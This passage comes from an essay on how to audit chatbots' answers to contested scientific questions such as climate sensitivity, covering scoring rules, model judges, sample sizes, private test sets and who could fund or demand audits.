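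The auditor should start each variation in a new chat and use the app if the claim is about the app. They should save the full answer, the date, the location, the account settings, the displayed version and copies of any pages the chatbot cites. Spreading the runs over several weeks makes it less likely that one bad day or one update will determine the result.

### Scoring two invented answers

Suppose a panel gives 15% to "below 2.5°C", 70% to "2.5 to 4°C" and 15% to "above 4°C". These figures and the two answers that follow are invented.

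Invented answer A: "Doubling carbon dioxide warms the planet by 3°C. Scientists agreed on the exact figure decades ago."

Invented answer B: "The IPCC's best estimate of the eventual warming is 3°C, with a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C. Lewis gets about 2.2°C with different statistics and inputs, and Hansen and Kharecha get about 4.5°C, partly from ice-age temperatures. Clouds are a major source of uncertainty, so the three views are equally plausible."

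The coverage list has six items: that the warming is eventual, the best estimate, the likely range, a lower estimate and the reason for it, a higher estimate and the reason for it, and a source of the uncertainty. Answer A covers one of the six, and answer B covers all of them.

The auditor can measure weight by asking ordinary readers to read one answer and divide 100 points among the three temperature ranges. This captures the impression the answer gives, which may differ from the probabilities the chatbot would state if asked. Suppose readers of A give the ranges 2, 96 and 2 points, and readers of B give each range about 33.

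The Brier score, a standard measure for probability forecasts, can turn these weights into a score. For a claim that is either true or false, it is

*Brier score* = (*p* − *o*)²

where *p* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Lower is better. Someone who is 90% sure scores 0.01 if right and 0.81 if wrong, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. With several possible outcomes, the auditor adds up the squared differences for all of them.

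Nobody yet knows which temperature range is right, so the auditor can't compute an ordinary Brier score for it. But if *f*ₖ is the weight an answer gives to range *k* and *e*ₖ is the panel's weight, the score to expect, assuming the panel's probabilities are correct, is

Σ (*f*ₖ − *e*ₖ)² + Σ *e*ₖ(1 − *e*ₖ)

The second sum is the same for every answer, because it depends only on the panel. The first sum is the penalty for departing from the panel's weights. It is about 0.10 for answer A (0.13² + 0.26² + 0.13²) and about 0.20 for answer B.

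An auditor can score a chatbot's stated confidence on checkable claims. Suppose the auditor asks chatbots A and B how sure each is of one claim in its answer, and both say 95%. A claimed that scientists agreed on the exact figure decades ago, which is false because the IPCC's 2013 assessment gave no best estimate. B's claim about the IPCC's likely range is true.

| | Invented answer A | Invented answer B |
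|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 1 of 6 items | 6 of 6 items |
| Weights conveyed (low, middle, high) | 2%, 96%, 2% | 33%, 33%, 33% |
| Penalty for weight (0 is best) | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Brier score for stated confidence (0 is best) | 0.90 | 0.0025 |

Answer B is much better on coverage and confidence but worse on weight, because its final clause presents three unequal views as equal. Deleting that clause would probably improve the answer a lot. A real audit would average the confidence score over many claims, since one claim is weak evidence of calibration.

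### Grading with model judges

Running three variations of each of 200 questions ten times would produce 6,000 answers, too many for a few specialists to grade. An auditor can use a model judge to grade most of them, but has to audit the judge's grading too.

In *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, Biskupski and Kleber (2026) tested 37 models as judges on 534 items, most of which required judging whether an answer contained something undesirable, such as harmful advice. GPT-4o agreed most closely with human labels, with an F1 score of 0.96. This score is the harmonic mean of the share of flagged items that deserved a flag and the share of items deserving a flag that got one. The best 12 models also gave the same verdict in more than 95% of comparisons between repeated runs.

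These results are less informative about difficult material. One person labeled all the items, so the score measures agreement with that person. The truthfulness test had only 68 items and supplied the right answers for reference. The small model Gemma 2 9B repeated its verdicts more consistently than GPT-4o but was less accurate, so consistency is a poor reason to choose a judge. Nearly all the judges did slightly or considerably worse when they reviewed their own first verdicts.

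A judge that repeats its verdict when asked in the same words may still change it when the instructions change. Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, gave five models the same grading tasks in five wordings, for example "Is the response understandable?" and "Is the response in the above conversation clear and easy to comprehend?" They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance:

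*κ* = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ)

Here *P*ₒ is the observed rate of agreement and *P*ₑ is the rate expected by chance. If two judges each pass 90% of answers, they would agree 82% of the time by chance (0.9² + 0.1²). Observed agreement of 91% would then give a kappa of only 0.5.

The model judges' kappa was 0.89 when the wording stayed the same. Subasic and colleagues write that it fell to 0.24 when the wording changed, although the results they list by task average 0.40. Ten people who followed the same reworded instructions had a kappa of 0.80. The researchers describe the human figures as normalized to a scale from 0 to 1, so the gap between people and models may be smaller than it looks if they did not normalize the models' figures the same way. The model judges were most stable when checking whether an answer followed from a given text (0.69) and less stable on matters such as overall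 quality (0.26).

The wording of the judge prompt could also change which model ranked first. When judges graded the correctness of answers to one set of reading questions, 43.3% of the positions in the ranking changed between wordings, and GPT-4o ranked anywhere from first to third. In one test of dialogue, however, the ranking never changed. If an auditor uses only one judge prompt, the published ranking may be a result of how that prompt was worded.

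Subasic and colleagues recommend pooling verdicts from several wordings. On three datasets, scores from the original wording correlated with human scores at 0.42 to 0.49. Averaging the five wordings raised the correlations to 0.54 or 0.55. Keeping only the cases in which more than half of the wordings agreed raised them to between 0.55 and 0.63, but this discards many of the hardest cases. On tasks scored on a scale, a majority of wordings agreed in only 59% of cases. An auditor could average the verdicts and send the cases without a majority to a specialist. The researchers acknowledge that some of the gain may come from repeated judging and not from the different wordings.

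A model can repeat the same verdict but give different reasons for it. In *The Stability Trap*, Shergadwala (2026) had four models check 320 machine-written performance reviews and career statements against yes-or-no criteria, with up to 30 repeats in each of several rounds. More than 99% of repeated verdicts agreed. But when the criterion was a limit of 200 words, the most common justification appeared in only about 19% of runs. A model might count 185 words in one run and 192 in the next, and pass the text both times.

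The judge's reason is then unreliable even if its verdict is correct. Unstable reasons are less worrying when several could be valid. When asked whether a statement was "action-oriented", for example, judges cited different verbs from run to run, and several of those verbs could have been good examples. Shergadwala advises auditors to use ordinary code for whatever code can check and to save model judges for questions of meaning. In the climate audit, code could check whether an answer contains the figures 2.5 and 4 and whether its links open. A judge would still have to decide whether the answer attributes the range to the IPCC and explains the dissent fairly.

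Shergadwala also shows why an auditor should report raw agreement alongside kappa. On one criterion, judges agreed 99.8% of the time but had a kappa of only 0.52. Kappa was low because nearly every text passed, which made the agreement expected by chance very high.

Specialists should grade a random sample of the answers that the judge has graded, without seeing its verdicts. The auditor can use this sample to correct the judge's total. If the judge passes a share *s* of acceptable answers and a share *u* of unacceptable ones, and passes a share *r* of all answers, then

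*true share acceptable* = (*r* − *u*) / (*s* − *u*)

Suppose the judge passes 95% of acceptable answers and 10% of unacceptable ones. If it passes 94% of a chatbot's answers, the true share of acceptable answers is (0.94 − 0.10) / (0.95 − 0.10), or about 99%. Most of the answers the judge fails are therefore acceptable. As chatbots improve, this correction matters more and the human-graded sample has to be larger.

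### What 10,000 answers are worth

An audit with 200 questions and 50 answers to each produces 10,000 answers, but these are not 10,000 independent pieces of evidence. If a chatbot gets a question wrong once, it is more likely to get the same question wrong again. The correlation between answers to the same question, *ρ*, is 0 if one answer reveals nothing about the next, and 1 if all the answers to a question are right or all are wrong. With *m* answers to each question, the design effect is

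*design effect* = 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

and dividing the number of answers by it gives the effective sample size. At a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.5 = 25.5. The 10,000 answers are therefore worth about 390 independent ones for estimating average accuracy. The table shows what other designs would achieve at the same correlation, with the 95% margin of error for a chatbot that is right 80% of the time.

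| Questions | Answers to each | Total answers | Effective sample | Margin of error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 200 | 200 | 5.5 |
| 200 | 5 | 1,000 | 333 | 4.3 |
| 200 | 50 | 10,000 | 392 | 4.0 |
| 2,000 | 5 | 10,000 | 3,333 | 1.4 |

Going from five answers to 50 on each question costs ten times as much and hardly narrows the margin of error. At this correlation, 200 questions can't give a more precise estimate than 400 independent answers would, however many times the auditor asks each one. An auditor who treated all 10,000 answers as independent would report a margin of 0.8 points, about a fifth of the real one.

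The best current models often repeat their errors, so the correlation between their answers to the same question is probably higher. At 0.9, the 10,000 answers would give only about as much information as 220 independent ones. Repeats are still useful for measuring stability, such as how often a chatbot answers a question correctly on all *k* tries. One sensible design is to ask a large set of questions a few times each, and a smaller random subset 50 times.

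Questions on the same topic can also test much of the same knowledge, as ten questions about climate sensitivity would, so the auditor should group them when calculating the margin of error. A simple way is to redraw whole groups at random, with replacement, a few thousand times and measure how much the result varies.

To compare two chatbots, the auditor should give them the same questions and analyze the difference on each question. Suppose both are tested on 200 questions, with 50 answers per question. If the auditor treats the results as separate samples, the margin of error for the difference between the chatbots is about 5.6 points. If the auditor instead analyzes the differences on individual questions, and these have a standard deviation of 25 points, the margin is 3.5 points. The auditor should also name the main comparisons in advance, because among 20 comparisons between equally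 good chatbots, about one will look significant at the usual 5% level by chance.

Auditors need much larger samples to detect rare failures. If a dangerous error occurs at a rate *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When *p* is 3/*n*, this chance is about 5%, so an auditor who sees no failures can rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 3/*n*. After 10,000 independent trials with no failures, the error rate could still be about 0.03%.

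With 50 answers to each of 200 questions, the limit could be much weaker, because some questions might trigger the error every time and others never. If the audit happened to include only questions that never trigger it, the repeats would add no information, and up to 3/200, or 1.5%, of users' questions could still trigger it. Ruling out a rate above one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 different questions.

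### Private questions and version records

Readers can check an audit only if they can see its questions, answer keys and the model's answers, but a company can then train its next model on them. An auditor can randomly divide the questions into a set to publish and a set to keep private, then compare later models' scores on the two.

Suppose a new model gets 92% of 200 public questions right and 81% of 200 private ones, with one answer to each. The 11-point difference is more than three times its standard error of 3.4 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The private questions are also unlikely to be harder, because the questions were split at random. The most likely explanation would be that the model was trained on the public set.

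If the questions and answer key are private, the auditor could change them after testing without anyone noticing. To prevent this, the auditor can publish a cryptographic hash of the private file before testing. A hash is a short code calculated from the file, and changing even one letter of the file would almost certainly change the code. When the auditor later retires the questions and publishes the file, anyone can check that it matches the hash.

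Asking a chatbot a private question also sends it to the company that runs the chatbot. The auditor can ask the company to agree not to keep the questions or train on them, but can't easily check whether it complies. It is safer to replace some of the private questions after each round and keep enough old ones to compare results over time.

For each result, the auditor should record how the test was run, including the model version, the settings, the judge's instructions and the judge's version. Before switching to a new judge, the auditor should have it regrade old answers. Otherwise, lower scores from a stricter judge could be mistaken for a decline in the chatbot.

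The keys also need dates. The IPCC's likely range for climate sensitivity was 1.5 to 4.5°C in 2013 and 2.5 to 4°C in 2021, so an answer that was current in 2014 would now be outdated. *Recent cloud controlling factor analyses indicate higher climate sensitivity* (Wilson Kemsley, Nowack and Ceppi, 2026) finds that clouds amplify warming and that all three of its methods point to a higher sensitivity, with the smallest increase coming from the method that combines several lines of evidence. Together with the central estimate from Cooper et al., this would be a good reason to ask the panel again, but not to change the key to match the newest paper.

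### Who could audit, and who would pay

Companies can test their products more cheaply and thoroughly than anyone else, because they have the logs and know when the model changes. They also have the most to gain from a good score. Full Fact reports that the head of Microsoft AI told the BBC there was broad agreement that companies should submit to independent auditors with access to their systems. He said these auditors could not be embedded in the companies. Full Fact agrees, but points out that recognizing the need for this scrutiny is different from providing it.

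Universities, scientific academies, consumer groups and fact-checking charities could all run audits. None has specialists in every field, so it might work best for one organization to handle sampling and statistics while scientific societies supply the panels. A society may have its own interest in a dispute, but drawing panelists by lot would limit its influence.

An auditor can do a good deal with ordinary accounts, but a cooperating company could also provide a sample of real questions, exact version numbers, notice of updates and the system prompt. The auditor would also need permission to send thousands of automated questions, which terms of use often restrict, and a promise that the company won't treat the test accounts differently. To check this, the auditor could ask some of the questions from accounts the company doesn't know about. The company could reasonably ask to see results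 early and correct factual errors, but it should not be able to block publication.

Specialists' time is likely to be a major cost. If three specialists each spend an hour per question on the answer keys for 200 questions, that is 600 hours before anyone grades an answer. If companies pay auditors directly, they can choose lenient ones. Companies could instead pay into a common fund that assigns auditors without consulting the companies. Foundations and governments could also pay, as could large buyers such as hospitals and school systems, which need the results before signing a contract. Each of these funders may have preferences about contested subjects, so the auditor should publish its funding sources and give no funder control over the keys.

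### Government buyers and official arbiters

Governments can demand audits as a condition of buying a model. In the United States, Executive Order 14319, which President Trump signed in July 2025, directs federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires a model to be truthful about factual matters and to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" requires it to be nonpartisan and bars developers from intentionally building partisan judgments into its answers, unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them. In December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies to ask vendors for documentation of their models and for a way to report outputs that break the principles.

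The requirement to acknowledge uncertainty suits an answer key for contested questions. But a vendor's own documentation is weaker evidence than an outside audit, and the principles don't settle who decides what is true or neutral. *The DOE Challenge to Sherwood's ECS Estimate* describes a report for one federal department that cited a median equilibrium climate sensitivity of 2.2°C to challenge the mainstream estimate. An agency that used that report as its answer key could mark down a chatbot for giving the IPCC's 3°C the most weight, while an agency that used the IPCC's assessment could mark down a chatbot centered on 2.2°C.

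The strongest objection to an official arbiter is that its answers could change with the government while the evidence stayed the same. Companies might also train one model to satisfy their largest customer and sell it to everyone, so an agency's view of a dispute would reach people who never agreed to it. Mistakes in an official answer key can also persist, because researchers who disagree would have to persuade officials as well as colleagues.

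Agencies still have to decide what to buy, and if they set no standard, they leave that decision to vendors. They could require an independent audit without writing the answer key themselves, and accept audits from several organizations with different panels. They could also focus on claims about the debate that anyone can check. Two auditors might publicly disagree about how much weight to give 4.5°C, but both would mark a chatbot wrong for attributing that figure to the IPCC.
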